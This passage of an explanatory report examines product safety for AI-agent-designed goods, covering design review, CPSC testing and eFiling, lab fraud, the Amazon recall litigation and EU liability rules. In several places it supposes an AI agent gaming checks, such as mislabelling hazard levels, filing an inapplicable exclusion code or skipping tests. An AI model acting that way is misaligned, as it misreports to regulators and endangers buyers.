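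These faults concern manufacturability, meaning whether a factory can reliably make and assemble the product. 凤凰网科技 doesn't mention safety compliance in its account of the test, so the account isn't evidence of how well Astra handles safety rules.

Yadav (2026) describes the same kinds of fault in robotics, arguing in *How AI-Driven Design Tools Are Missing the Mechanical Reality of Robotics* that AI is very good at generating designs but that motion, variation and manufacturing keep exposing its limits. The article is about robots, and OpenAI tested a single device, but both suggest that a design can look finished on screen when an experienced person can see that it isn't.

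This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the engineer's approval. Review was still necessary after a strong model had done the design, and it dealt with problems that depend on knowing a particular factory. But faults of this kind are usually noticed in production. A peg that doesn't fit stops the assembly line, and the factory complains because its own time and money are at stake. The folding stool's scissoring legs would go together perfectly, so assembly wouldn't expose the hazard. A team can therefore be good at preparing a design for production and still miss the hazard, unless somebody has the job of looking for it.

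Some faults belong to both kinds. If the agent forgets to specify a tolerance for the slot that holds the stool's catch, the slot may come out half a millimeter too narrow. The catch may then click without closing fully, and someone using the stool could fall. An engineer who checks tolerances on the parts that keep a user safe is therefore checking for both kinds of fault.

Even with direct edits banned, the two team members could steer the model a long way by telling it what to change, and they knew what good hardware looks like. The founder of a one-person business might get a worse device from the same model, and would have no hardware team to review it.

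OpenAI's hardware and infrastructure teams also use Codex and ChatGPT to review designs and to create computer models and manufacturing drawings. The hardware team's use of the AI models, measured by the amount of text and other data they process, had grown 23-fold since February. An engineer who asks a model to review a drawing may well catch more errors. But if the same model made the drawing, it may miss the same errors again, and the engineer's signature would then reflect less independent thought than it seems to.

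### What regulators already ask for

In 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began requiring makers of most medical devices to hold formal design reviews at set stages, with at least one reviewer who had no direct responsibility for the stage under review. Someone also had to approve, sign and date the design documents before release. In February 2026, the FDA replaced its own text with the international standard ISO 13485, which also requires approval before release.

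A companion standard, ISO 14971, covers the hazard analysis, which starts from the product's intended use and foreseeable misuse. The maker should first try to design out each hazard, then guard against it, and only then rely on a warning. For the stool, that means widening the gap at the hinge before relying on a sticker that warns about pinched fingers. Device makers still have recalls. Their experience shows that companies can work this way, but not how many injuries it prevents, because we can't observe the same industry without design reviews.

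The European Union has a milder requirement for consumer goods. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since December 2024. Before putting a product on the market, its manufacturer must carry out an internal risk analysis and draw up technical documentation. The manufacturer must keep the documentation up to date, hold it for ten years and give it to the authorities if they ask. For the stool, the founder is responsible for all of this.

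The regulation defines safety much as the engineer does. A safe product presents no risk, or only the minimum acceptable risks, under normal or reasonably foreseeable use. Anyone assessing a product must consider, among other things, who will use it, what other products they will use with it, and whether it looks like food or a children's product. They would therefore have to consider the frog even if the founder never meant the stool for a child.

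A product that follows a standard is presumed safe only for the risks that the standard covers, and authorities can still act on evidence that it is dangerous. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) tell manufacturers to fully assess any risk that the standards leave out. The guidelines offer an optional template, effectively a simple hazard table without scores, in which the manufacturer describes each potential risk separately and says what they have done about it.

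Each version of a product also needs its own documentation if it differs from the others in color, composition or function in a way that may affect safety. An agent that accepts a substitute material could therefore leave the documentation out of date within hours.

The duty still falls well short of an engineer's approval at design release, mainly because the analysis isn't due until the product goes on the market. The founder could lawfully write it while 500 stools are on a ship, when changing the hinge would mean scrapping them. The European Commission urges manufacturers to think about risk at the design stage so that products are "safe by design", but its guidelines are not binding. The regulation also doesn't require an engineer or an independent reviewer. An agent could fill in the template within seconds, and if the same agent designed the stool, it would probably leave out the hazards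 it missed in the design.

The documentation duty also does not apply to goods covered by the EU's harmonized product laws, such as toys, which have their own procedures. According to the European Commission, furniture, childcare articles and gymnastic equipment have no such specific law, so the regulation applies to them in full. The United States has no general duty of this kind for consumer products.

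### What a review costs a small seller

The most practical objection is the price. If an engineer charges $150 an hour and spends eight hours on the stool, the review costs $1,200. A large company ordering 20,000 stools would hardly notice the extra 6 cents each. For the founder's order of 500, the review adds $2.40 per stool, or 30% to the cost of the goods if the factory charges $8 for each one.

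Agents make the cost of review a bigger problem because they make it practical to sell many products in small batches. A founder who launches ten designs a year would pay for ten reviews. Some founders would give up, and others would find a reviewer who signs quickly and asks few questions. That might be worse than no review, because the signature would reassure people. A rule that only large companies can afford to follow properly also protects those companies from competition.

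Supporters reply that the depth of a review can depend on the hazard. The European Commission's guidelines apply to businesses of every size, but the detail in the technical file should be proportionate to the product's complexity and possible risks. The FDA goes further for low-risk products, exempting most of the simplest devices, such as tongue depressors, from its design controls.

A cotton tote bag might need only half a page, written by the founder alone. The folding stool might need an afternoon with an engineer, and a heated blanket or anything for a baby might need several specialists. Reviews can also build on one another. Once an engineer has approved the stool's hinge and catch, a taller version with the same parts needs a new check for tipping, but probably not another review of the hinge. The founder pays to review only the designs that reach release, not the nine ideas dropped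 along the way.

This answers much of the objection, but it makes it very important to sort products correctly into low and high hazard. An agent trying to keep costs down has a reason to describe every product as low hazard, much as it might add "for professional use only" to escape a magnet limit. The sorting should therefore depend on the parts list. A design with a battery, a heating element, a magnet, a long cord, a folding joint or any part that has to bear a person's weight would go to an engineer, whatever the brief says.

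Some dangerous products will look harmless in the design. A scented candle in the shape of a cupcake contains only wax, fragrance and a wick. A screening system that looks for risky parts could flag the wick as a fire hazard but easily miss the risk that a two-year-old might take a bite.

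## The case for independent testing before import or sale

An engineer and a checking program both work from design files, which describe a product that doesn't exist yet. Supporters of independent testing think these files prove very little about the product that reaches a buyer. A drawing can specify lead-free paint, but it takes a chemical test to find out whether the factory used it. Supporters also worry about bias, because the founder and the factory make money only if the order goes ahead. They want someone else to decide whether the product passes, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

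Suppose an agent designs a wooden pull-along duck for two-year-olds, with a painted body, soft plastic tires, and wheels glued to steel axles. At the laboratory, a technician drops the duck four times from about three feet onto a hard floor, then twists and pulls the wheels. The duck fails if a piece comes off and fits inside the small parts cylinder, the same gauge that applied to the magnetic desk toy. The technician also scrapes off some paint and measures the lead in it. Checking the drawings could not reveal that a worker was running low on glue when attaching the wheels.

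A laboratory can test a toy duck without knowing whether a person or an agent designed it. If a wheel comes off, the duck fails, however well the agent argued for the design. The same test will work on designs from next year's AI models.

### What US law requires

Since 2008, US law has required any children's product covered by a federal children's safety rule to pass tests at a CPSC-accepted laboratory. Several of these rules cover the duck. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, gives the chemical limits. Paint may contain at most 90 parts per million of lead, and other parts that a child can reach may contain at most 100. The limit for certain phthalates (softening chemicals) in the soft tires is 1,000 parts per million. The duck must also pass the small parts test and meet the toy standard, ASTM F963.

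By September 2025 the CPSC had accepted 702 laboratories. Of these, 606 were independent and 59 belonged to governments. The other 37 belonged to manufacturers and had to show that their owners couldn't influence the results. The CPSC accepts each laboratory for specific rules, according to its *Third Party Testing Guidance*, so the founder might need one laboratory for the paint and another for the wheels.

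Once the duck passes, the importer issues a Children's Product Certificate. The CPSC requires seven pieces of information on it:

- a description that matches this product and no other
- every children's safety rule that applies
- the importer's name and contact details
- the person who keeps the test records
- the date and place of manufacture
- the date and place of testing
- the laboratory

CPSC's *Certificates of Compliance* (2025) also requires the importer to attest that the product complies and to keep the test records for at least five years. Lying on the certificate is a federal crime. The importer may rely on tests that the factory arranged but remains legally responsible for the certificate's accuracy.

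Some tests can take place before the toy duck is made. A laboratory can test the plastic pellets for lead before the factory molds them into tires, as CPSC's *Component Part Testing* explains with a similar toy, but it needs the finished product for the small parts test. A few children's products, such as some blankets, need a certificate but no laboratory testing. Makers who register with the CPSC as small-batch manufacturers can skip outside tests for some rules.

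For other regulated products, such as the reading light for adults, the importer issues a General Certificate of Conformity. It contains much the same information, but the importer can base it on a test of every unit or on a "reasonable testing program", without using an outside laboratory. Products that no such rule covers need no certificate, so the adults' folding stool could enter the country untested.

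A certificate covers the version of the duck that the laboratory tested. CPSC's *Material Change Testing* defines a material change as one to the design, manufacturing process or source of parts that could affect whether the product meets the rules. After such a change, a laboratory must retest the product or the changed part, and the importer must issue a new certificate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material change* (2012) applies this duty to any change that a manufacturer "exercising due care knows, or should know" could affect compliance. A founder whose agent accepted a different paint overnight may not have known about the change, but would struggle to argue that they shouldn't have known.

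A children's product in continuous production needs new outside tests at least once a year, even if nothing about it changes. CPSC's *Periodic Testing* allows two years between tests if the maker has a written plan for keeping production consistent, and three if an accredited laboratory carries out continued testing. The importer is responsible for periodic testing of goods made abroad. A founder who orders 500 ducks once may never need a periodic test, but one whose agent reorders every month soon will. According to CPSC's *Initial Testing*, an importer who can't tell what the factory has changed may have to test every new shipment.

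### Filing the certificate at the border

Until July 2026, importers had to show the CPSC a certificate only when it asked for one. The agency usually asked after choosing a shipment to examine, so it couldn't use certificates to make the choice. On July 8 it began requiring importers to file the certificate data electronically when the goods enter the country. The CPSC (2026) stressed that electronic filing creates no new testing duties and doesn't apply to domestic manufacturers.

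Importers have more time to begin filing for goods that first enter a foreign-trade zone, an area inside the United States that customs law treats largely as foreign territory. Filing for goods that leave these zones for sale or storage starts on January 8, 2027 (Nordqvist, 2026, *US product safety e-filing rules reach foreign-trade zone shipments in January*).

An importer can have a customs broker file all the data for each shipment, or store the certificate in the CPSC's Product Registry and give the broker three codes that identify the certifier, the product and the version. According to Product Law Perspective's *New CPSC eFiling Requirement* (2026), the importer must enter data for mailed goods in the registry beforehand, because the customs system can't process it.

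The exemptions are narrow. CPSC's *eFiling Frequently Asked Questions* exempts gifts between individuals, used goods that predate the relevant rule, and samples that will never reach consumers. Products that don't need a certificate are also exempt, but low-value shipments are not, so even a single duck shipped from the factory to a parent's house needs a filing. If a rule covers a product but excuses it from a test, the importer must file a code for the exclusion, as Arnold & Porter's *CPSC eFiling Requirement Takes Effect One Year From Today* (2025) explains. An agent could therefore try to get the duck through by filing an exclusion code that doesn't apply, which is easier than changing the paint.

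Goods can still proceed without a filing, so filing is not yet a strict checkpoint. The CPSC said the customs system would at first send only a warning when data are missing, and that the agency did not intend to have goods refused for that reason alone. It plans to use the data to adjust each shipment's risk score, and it can still ask customs to seize products that break the rules. In January 2026, GAO found that the CPSC had no plan for ensuring that importers file accurately and on time, and the CPSC agreed that it should have one.

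The CPSC can inspect very few imports. In fiscal year 2024, about 140 million shipments of children's products entered the country. CPSC staff examined roughly 66,000 shipments of all product types, so they saw fewer than one in 2,000 of the children's shipments. As of August 2025, they worked at 23 of the 328 ports. Former staff fear that more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*.

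Still, there is some evidence that certificates help inspectors know where to look. CPSC's *eFiling Certificate of Compliance Study Assessment* (2018) examined 843 import entries containing toys, pacifiers, baby clothes, bicycles or lighters. It recorded how quickly each importer could produce a certificate and whether the goods broke a safety rule.

| When the certificate arrived | Entries | Entries with a violation |
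|---|---|---|
| With the shipment | 71 | 1 (1%) |
| Within 24 hours of a request | 561 | 28 (5%) |
| More than 24 hours after a request | 89 | 14 (16%) |
| Never | 122 | 32 (26%) |

The agency's best existing predictor would have flagged only four of the 32 violations in the last row. But staff had already picked these entries for examination, so the percentages don't describe imports in general. Of the 721 entries that had a certificate, 43 (about 6%) still broke a rule.

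I'd expect agents to weaken the pattern.

A business that can find its paperwork within a day probably also takes more care over its products, which may explain much of the difference. An agent can fill in a certificate's seven fields in seconds, as easily for a careless founder as for a careful one, so a prompt certificate from an agent would be much weaker evidence about the goods.

### Who tests in Europe

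The European Union requires outside assessment less often. For most goods that need a CE mark, the law sets out one or more assessment procedures, and the maker's options depend on the product. When the law requires outside assessment, it must be done by a notified body, an organization that a national government has designated for this work.

In Europe, a toy maker may declare its own toy compliant if recognized standards cover all the toy's risks and the maker has followed them. Otherwise, a notified body must examine a model of the toy. The duck would therefore need an accepted laboratory in the United States but probably no outside body in Europe. Many makers pay a laboratory anyway, since they need test results for their files.

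| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Painted duck for two-year-olds | CPSC-accepted laboratory tests it | Maker can usually declare it compliant alone |
| Bicycle helmet for adults | Maker or importer certifies it from a testing program | Notified body examines a model |
| Electric kettle | No CPSC certificate | Maker declares it compliant alone |
| Folding stool for adults | No CPSC certificate | Maker analyzes the risks, with no CE mark |

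Europe requires stricter checks on protective equipment as the danger increases. A maker can declare on its own that ordinary sunglasses comply. For a bicycle helmet, a notified body must examine the model, and the maker then confirms that the helmets it produces match it. For a life jacket, a notified body must also keep checking production, because later copies can be badly made even if the sample was good.

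### A pass for the wrong duck

A laboratory tests what the client orders. If the agent describes a wheeled toy duck as a nursery ornament, or asks only for a lead test, the laboratory can accurately report a pass even though the wheels come off. CPSC's *Selecting a Third Party Laboratory* advises small businesses to get two or three estimates, each with an itemized list of tests. The advice is about price, but a test that appears on only one of the lists has probably been overlooked in the others.

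The agent might not order a test because the factory already has a report. Suppose the factory sends a PDF report for a duck it made in 2023, which cites the right standard and shows a pass. That duck may have used different paint or glue, or been made for older children. An agent that checks only the standard and the result will still accept the report. Nordqvist describes an innocent version of the same mistake, in which a retailer imports several variations of a product under similar item numbers and the broker cites the certificate for the wrong one.

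Some test reports are false. The CPSC lists laboratories it no longer accepts and gives its reasons. It found that a laboratory in Dongguan, China, had fraudulently used another laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 test reports over roughly ten years. A Chinese government body had penalized a laboratory in Shenzhen for offenses that included issuing false reports. The CPSC permanently withdrew its acceptance of both laboratories in 2024.

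In January 2026 the CPSC (2026) removed four more laboratories in China. One had falsified reports and moved without telling the CPSC, and two had concealed the loss or suspension of their accreditation. The fourth had passed furniture that later failed independent tip-over tests. Companies with reports from any of the four had to test again before importing or selling the products. A report that an agent accepted in December could therefore be useless in January, even if the laboratory had done that test honestly.

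It is hard to tell how common such fraud is. Between 2014 and August 2025 the CPSC opened 21 investigations of laboratories, and information from outsiders prompted 19 of them, according to GAO. The CPSC analyzes past violations for laboratories that manufacturers own, but it has not done so regularly for independent or government laboratories. Yet both laboratories that lost acceptance in 2024 were independent. An independent laboratory has no share in the duck's profits, but its customers include factories, and a factory that dislikes its results can hire another laboratory.

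A factory can also change a part after the product passes a genuine test. In August 2007, Mattel recalled about 967,000 Fisher-Price toys in the United States because their paint contained too much lead. A contract factory in China had used a pigment that Mattel had not approved. The scandal was one reason Congress required outside testing the following year. People made that substitution, but an AI agent bargaining overnight with several factories could accept a similar one and count it as a saving. *Mastering US CPSIA Certification for Children's Products* (2025), a guide from the testing company Eurofins, calls a supplier's change of zipper on a children's hoodie "an everyday occurrence", though Eurofins has a commercial interest in that view because it sells the retests.

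Samples can differ from production goods even when the parts list is the same. A skilled worker might make the sample and let the glue set for two days, while the production line allows two hours.

### Tying the test to the shipment

Supporters of testing have practical answers to most of these problems. The simplest is to ask the laboratory whether it issued the report, using contact details from an official list rather than the PDF. A call to the laboratory whose emblem appeared on those 690 reports might have exposed the fraud years earlier. An agent is well suited to this because it can send the same query for every report, while also comparing the report's photographs, materials and model number with the current design.

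The agent should also check that the CPSC currently accepts the laboratory for each test, though the agency's information can be out of date. One laboratory withdrew in August 2024, but its details stayed on the public search page until August 2025. In another case, after receiving an email from Amazon, the CPSC asked the Chinese accreditation body about a laboratory and learned that the laboratory had lost its accreditation.

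Electronic filing could make such checks routine. The importer must name the laboratory, so a program can compare the name with the list before the goods arrive. However, the CPSC does not require the test report's number or web link. If it did, and laboratories confirmed them automatically, a borrowed report would be much harder to use.

To deal with substitutions, the buyer can have an inspector take ducks from the finished cartons, seal them in a bag and send them to the laboratory, so that the factory can't choose its best work. Batch records link the tested ducks to the rest by listing the tin of paint and delivery of glue used for each carton. If the paint changed halfway through, the laboratory needs ducks from both halves. The payment tool could hold back the final payment until the results arrive, which would make the test a checkpoint.

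A sensible importer would test before production and again on finished units. The CPSC's 2018 study found that certificates with a test date later than the manufacturing date were more than three times as likely to involve a violation, which seems to count against testing finished goods. But a likely explanation is that careless importers leave testing until the goods are ready. The analysis also included only 61 certificates with violations, and staff warned against treating the pattern as conclusive.

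Testing a few units works best for faults that every unit shares. If the paint contains lead, any duck from that batch will show it. Suppose instead that 10 ducks out of 500 have badly glued wheels, and the laboratory tests five at random. The chance that all five are sound is:

(490/500) × (489/499) × (488/498) × (487/497) × (486/496) ≈ 0.90

The laboratory would miss the problem 90% of the time. An inspector who pulls on the wheels of 50 ducks before shipment would miss it only about 35% of the time. But an inspector can't see lead, so the shipment needs both checks.

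### What testing costs in money and days

Prices vary widely, but a laboratory might charge $500 to $1,000 to test a toy as simple as the duck, and more for one with many colors, fabrics or electronics. Results typically take a week or two, including the time to ship the samples. A day's inspection at a Chinese factory costs around $300. If the laboratory charges $750, testing and inspection together add $2.10 to each of 500 ducks, or 35% of a factory price of $6. On an order of 20,000, the same $1,050 adds about 5 cents per duck, though a larger order would need more inspection.

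Whether the delay matters depends largely on how the goods travel. Ducks shipped across the Pacific spend several weeks at sea, so another week or two at a laboratory is unlikely to ruin the business. For a seller who sends small batches by air to catch a trend, testing could take longer than delivery. An agent that has measured how fast interest in ducks is fading would have a strong commercial reason to skip the test or use the factory's old report.

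Failing to supply a certificate, or issuing a false one, can lead to civil penalties and, in serious cases, criminal ones. Eurofins puts the maximum civil penalty at $120,000 per violation and over $17 million for a related series of violations. But a founder who knows how few shipments the CPSC examines may not be very worried about these penalties.

The cost of retesting could at least discourage careless substitutions. If a cheaper paint saves 2 cents per duck, the founder saves $10 on an order of 500. Even a $60 test of the new paint would cost six times that. An agent that compares only the factories' prices would accept the cheaper paint, but one that had to include the cost of the retest would turn it down.

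## The case for placing the duty on marketplaces and importers

A safety duty does little good if nobody can enforce it. A one-person brand may have closed by the time its product hurts someone, the factory may be on another continent, and an agent can't pay a fine. But many of the goods people buy online pass through a few marketplaces and warehouses, run by companies that regulators can reach and that have records of who bought what. The CPSC and American consumer groups want the law to hold those companies responsible.

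An agent designing a folding travel hair dryer might specify a slim plug because buyers of rival dryers complain about the bulky one. But the bulky plug contains a device that cuts the power if the dryer falls into water. Without that device, a dryer that slips into a full sink can electrocute the person who reaches for it, even if the dryer is switched off. Since 2011 a CPSC rule has classed hand-held dryers without this protection as a substantial product hazard, a danger serious enough to justify a recall. The rule doesn't require a certificate, though, so the dryers can arrive at a port untested.

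The founder imports 500 dryers, sends them to an Amazon warehouse, sells 400 and closes the business. Somebody now has to warn the 400 buyers. The factory doesn't know who they are, but Amazon has their email addresses and can stop the sale of the remaining 100 dryers.

Giving importers the legal duties of a manufacturer is most useful when the importer is an established company with staff and assets. If an agent lets one person working alone import 500 hair dryers, that person may be almost as hard to hold to account as the factory, and it becomes more important to place duties on the marketplace.

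### The products in Amazon's warehouses

Independent businesses account for more than 60% of sales in Amazon's store, by the company's own count. They can pay for a service called Fulfillment by Amazon, in which Amazon stores, packs and ships their goods and handles returns. The seller sets the price and owns the goods until a customer buys them.

Between January 2020 and March 2021, the CPSC told Amazon that three kinds of product in this service were dangerous. Some hair dryers had no immersion protection, and some children's sleepwear failed to meet federal flammability requirements. Some carbon monoxide detectors didn't sound within 15 minutes in air containing 400 parts per million of the gas, a concentration that can kill within a few hours.

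According to Amazon's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which opened its later lawsuit, the company then took the products off sale and destroyed the units in its warehouses. It emailed all 376,009 buyers, telling them to stop using the products and throw them away. It also credited each buyer's account with the full price, over $21 million in total.

The CPSC wanted a formal recall, and in July 2021 its commissioners voted 3–1 to bring an administrative complaint against Amazon. A judge within the agency hears such a case first, and the commissioners can then review it. The judge found that Amazon was a distributor of the products and had to take steps such as recalling them. Both sides appealed. On July 29, 2024, all five commissioners agreed that Amazon was a distributor and was responsible for recalling more than 400,000 units. Consumer Reports called the decision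 an important precedent for online safety.

The final order followed in January 2025. CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies* lists its terms. Amazon must keep the recall notices on its website for at least five years. It must also email the original buyers again, refund anyone who proves they destroyed or disposed of the product, and send the CPSC monthly progress reports for five years.

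Much of this repeats what Amazon had already done, and the two sides disagree about whether repeating it has any value. An email to the buyer may never reach someone who received the hair dryer as a gift or bought it at a yard sale, but a public notice might. A refund that depends on proof of disposal also gives people a financial reason to throw away a dryer that still works, which they don't have if they already got their money back.

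### Is Amazon a delivery company?

Amazon sued in March 2025. It had agreed during the agency's case that the products were hazardous, so the dispute was about who had to recall them and how. The company's best argument rests on an exemption that Congress added to the law in 2008 for third-party logistics providers. A third-party logistics provider is a business that "solely receives, holds, or otherwise transports" a product in the ordinary course of business without taking legal ownership of it. Such a business does not become a distributor merely by receiving or transporting goods. The exemption stops the CPSC from ordering a parcel carrier to recall a toaster that it only delivered.

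Amazon received, held and transported the hair dryers but never owned them. It also points out that it launched Fulfillment by Amazon in 2007, a year before Congress wrote the exemption, and that a trade magazine was already describing it as a new logistics company. Congress therefore had reason to know such services existed.

The case depends largely on the word "solely". The commissioners accepted that a logistics company can do small related jobs, such as taking inventory or checking the contents of a damaged box. But they concluded that Amazon did far more, and called the question "not a close case".

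Amazon replies that inspecting goods, tracking parcels and processing returns are normal work for a logistics company. It also reads "solely" more narrowly, as limiting only how a company distributes goods, not what other businesses it runs. UPS stores, for example, offer accounting and financial services, and nobody thinks this makes UPS the distributor of everything in its trucks.

This is a good objection to the broadest version of the CPSC's position, but UPS's accounting service has nothing to do with any particular toaster. Amazon, by contrast, runs the website where the buyer finds a hair dryer, takes the payment, ships the dryer and handles its return. Consumer Reports' *Amazon refuses to take legal responsibility for consumer safety* rejects the comparison with a delivery service and says that Amazon should have to carry out recalls.

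Amazon also had a fair complaint about the procedure. Robert Adler, the CPSC's acting chairman in 2021, had admitted that the law was "not perfectly clear" on whether it covered the service. The agency could have written a rule clarifying the obligations of Amazon and its competitors, but it brought a test case against Amazon instead.

Amazon also objected to the remedies. The law allows the CPSC to order a notice only if the public needs it for adequate protection, and Amazon argued that a second email years after the sale did not meet that standard. It also said that the law provides for refunds but not second refunds, and that buyers would not have gotten their money until 2025 if it had waited for the agency's order.

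Amazon's last argument was that the agency's structure was unconstitutional and its order void, because the law let the president fire commissioners only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. By late 2025 the Justice Department agreed that this limit on firing was unconstitutional but said the agency's powers were still valid, according to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon Repeats View that Anti-Firing Restriction Negates CPSC Actions* (2025).

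Other courts have since dealt with much of the first point. President Trump fired three CPSC commissioners in May 2025, and a federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the Constitution allowed it, as Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reports. All three had voted for the order against Amazon, but the administration that fired them later defended the order in court, so support for it was not confined to one party.

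### The judgment of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, the federal district court in Maryland ruled for the CPSC. It granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial, and dismissed Amazon's complaint. The CPSC called the ruling "an important milestone" in applying the law to online commerce.

The court's reasoning does not appear to be public. The CPSC's announcement links to the order and describes its result, but Cedar News' *Amazon Fails to Shut Down Product Safety Agency’s Recall Order* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg Law item, says the court entered the order under seal. The court may have held that any service beyond storage and delivery takes a company outside the exemption, or only that Amazon's combination of services did. A small warehouse business that also handles returns can't tell from the result whether it is now a distributor.

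Amazon told Dow Jones Newswires that it was "reviewing our options", according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). It also said it had already carried out many of the remedies. No appeal had been reported by early December, but the company has until late January 2027 to file one. The CPSC had suspended its order until 14 days after the final judgment, so the order takes effect on December 8, 2026, unless the agency or a court suspends it again.

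An appeal would go to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court that has already decided a related question in Amazon's favor. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), an insurer sued over a headlamp that had set fire to a house. Amazon had stored and shipped the headlamp for another business, and the court held that Amazon was not the seller under Maryland law because it had never owned the headlamp. That precedent is of limited help to Amazon because the federal definition of a distributor includes businesses that hold goods for sale or distribution, whether or not they own them. The judges would still have to interpret the word "solely".

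Even if the CPSC wins any appeal, the judgment covers recalls and does not require Amazon to check a product before selling it. *The CPSC and Amazon*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, lists reporting and recall duties for a distributor that all begin when somebody learns of a danger. Amazon could meet all these duties and still deliver 400 of the travel hair dryers before anyone looked at the plug.

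A separate part of the law comes closer to a check before sale, because it forbids selling or distributing a product that breaks a mandatory standard. But it generally excuses a business that holds a certificate of compliance and doesn't know that the certificate is wrong. A marketplace therefore has a legal reason to collect certificates, but much less reason to verify them.

The order also covers only goods that Amazon stored and shipped. A founder who stores and ships the dryers himself or herself can still sell them on Amazon, and the ruling doesn't make Amazon their distributor. Another federal law, the INFORM Consumers Act, has required marketplaces since 2023 to verify the identity of sellers who make at least 200 sales totaling $5,000 or more within a year. That should make some founders easier to find, but it doesn't require marketplaces to check the products.

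Nearly seven years passed between the CPSC's first message to Amazon and the judgment. The next case should be faster because there is now a ruling to rely on, but an agent can take a product from idea to order in days.

### Injured buyers and state law

A recall order does not compensate anyone for an injury. In the United States, injured people sue mainly under state law, and most states hold businesses strictly liable for selling defective products, which means they have to pay even if they were careful. A strict liability suit against a marketplace therefore depends on whether it counts as a seller, which varies by state.

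A Pennsylvania woman was walking her dog when a ring on its collar broke. The retractable leash sprang back and permanently blinded her in one eye. She had bought the collar on Amazon from a business called The Furry Gang, which neither she nor Amazon could later find. In July 2019, in *Oberdorf v. Amazon*, a federal appeals panel held by two votes to one that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law. The majority reasoned that Amazon might be the only business the victim could sue, and that it could remove unsafe goods from its site and spread the cost of injuries through its fees.

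This is close to the CPSC's reason for wanting marketplaces to be responsible for recalls, and it would apply if the founder behind an agent's hair dryer had disappeared. But the full appeals court set the ruling aside and asked Pennsylvania's highest court to decide the question. The parties settled before that court could answer, so *Oberdorf* is influential as an argument but has no legal force.

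*Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) is a firmer precedent. A replacement laptop battery exploded and badly burned a woman in California. A Hong Kong company had sold it under another name, and Amazon had stored and shipped it. A state appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, regardless of how its role was labeled, because it was "pivotal in bringing the product here to the consumer". The state's supreme court declined to review the decision.

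A year later, in *Loomis v. Amazon*, another California appeals court extended the principle to a hoverboard that had caught fire while charging. This time the seller had shipped the product itself, and Amazon had never handled it. The court still thought that Amazon's control over the listing, the payment and contact with the buyer made it a link in the chain of distribution. Both California decisions allowed the injured buyers to continue with their claims, but neither ordered Amazon to pay.

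The supreme courts of Ohio and Texas disagreed. *Stiner v. Amazon* (2020) concerned an 18-year-old in Ohio who died after taking caffeine powder that a friend had bought through the site. The seller had stored and shipped the powder, and the court held that Amazon had too little control over it to be a supplier under the state's liability statute.

*Amazon v. McMillan* (2021) involved the same hazard as the reading light. A toddler in Texas swallowed a coin battery from a replacement remote control, and the battery permanently injured her esophagus. A third party sold the remote, but Amazon stored and delivered it. The Texas court nevertheless held that Amazon was not a seller under state law, because a seller must give up ownership of the product and Amazon never owned the remote.

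The courts were interpreting different state laws and disagreed about how much ownership matters. Storage doesn't explain the results, since Amazon won in Texas although it had kept the remote in its own warehouse, and lost in California over a hoverboard it had never handled. If the travel hair dryer injures someone in Los Angeles, they can probably sue Amazon. Someone injured the same way in Houston probably can't, and may have nobody else to sue.

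The federal judgment of November 2026 doesn't change this, because counting as a distributor for recall purposes doesn't make a company a seller under state injury law.

### What Europe asks for before a sale

EU law is clearer about duties before a sale. The General Product Safety Regulation requires an importer to make sure that a product is safe before putting it on the market, and that the manufacturer has analyzed the risks and drawn up the technical documentation. A distributor must check that the product carries the required names, identification and warnings. These duties apply to every consumer product the regulation covers, whether or not it has injured anyone.

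Each product must have a business in the EU that takes responsibility for it. This can be the maker, an importer, a representative the maker has authorized in writing or, if there is nobody else, the fulfillment company that stores and ships the goods. Where the risks call for it, that business must regularly check that the product matches its documentation and show authorities evidence of the checks.

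Online marketplaces have lighter duties. They must register with Safety Gate, give authorities a contact point and have internal procedures for product safety. A marketplace has two working days to act on an authority's order to remove a dangerous product, and three to deal with a safety complaint from anyone else. After a recall, it must contact the affected buyers directly, much as the CPSC has ordered Amazon to do.

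The closest thing to a marketplace checkpoint is a check of the product listing. The listing must show the maker's name and contact details, the responsible business in the EU if the maker is elsewhere, a picture of the product and any warnings. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most marketplaces to use their best efforts to check that the seller has provided this information before the listing goes live. After that, they must make reasonable efforts to check a random selection of products against official databases of dangerous goods.

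These checks would catch the founder who left out the warnings but not a new hair dryer with a dangerous plug, because the product would have a name, an address and a picture, and it wouldn't be in any database yet. EU law doesn't require marketplaces to monitor everything sellers post or to test anything.

The EU also adopted a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024, which its members must write into national law by December 9, 2026. It will apply to products that go on the market after that date. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and lets injured people sue more kinds of businesses.

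Suppose the founder is in Ohio and sells the dryer in Germany under their own brand, and an overheating handle burns someone in Munich. The founder is liable as the manufacturer but may be hard to sue. The victim can also claim against the company that imported the dryer into the EU or against the manufacturer's authorized representative. If neither exists in the EU, the fulfillment company is liable, even though it never owned the dryer.

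A marketplace is the last business to be held liable, and only if it presented the dryer in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace, or a seller under its control, was supplying it. The victim must also have been unable to identify another liable business in the EU. The marketplace then has a month to name one, or to name its own supplier, and avoids liability if it does. A product cannot legally be on sale in the EU without a responsible business there, so a marketplace that checks for one will usually be able to name it.

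Some companies charge a modest yearly fee to act as the authorized representatives of foreign sellers. Under the new directive, such a company might have to compensate the person in Munich, so one that represents hundreds of small brands may want to know much more about the hair dryers they sell.

### Who made the hair dryer?

When an agent designs a product, the first difficulty is deciding who counts as its maker. Existing law largely settles this for safety duties, because they depend on who makes, imports or sells the product, not on who designed it. The law is less clear about who must compensate people the product injures.

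| Who | What is settled | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Counts as the manufacturer after importing the dryer into the US or selling it in the EU under their own brand | Whether the agent's supplier must share the cost of a claim |
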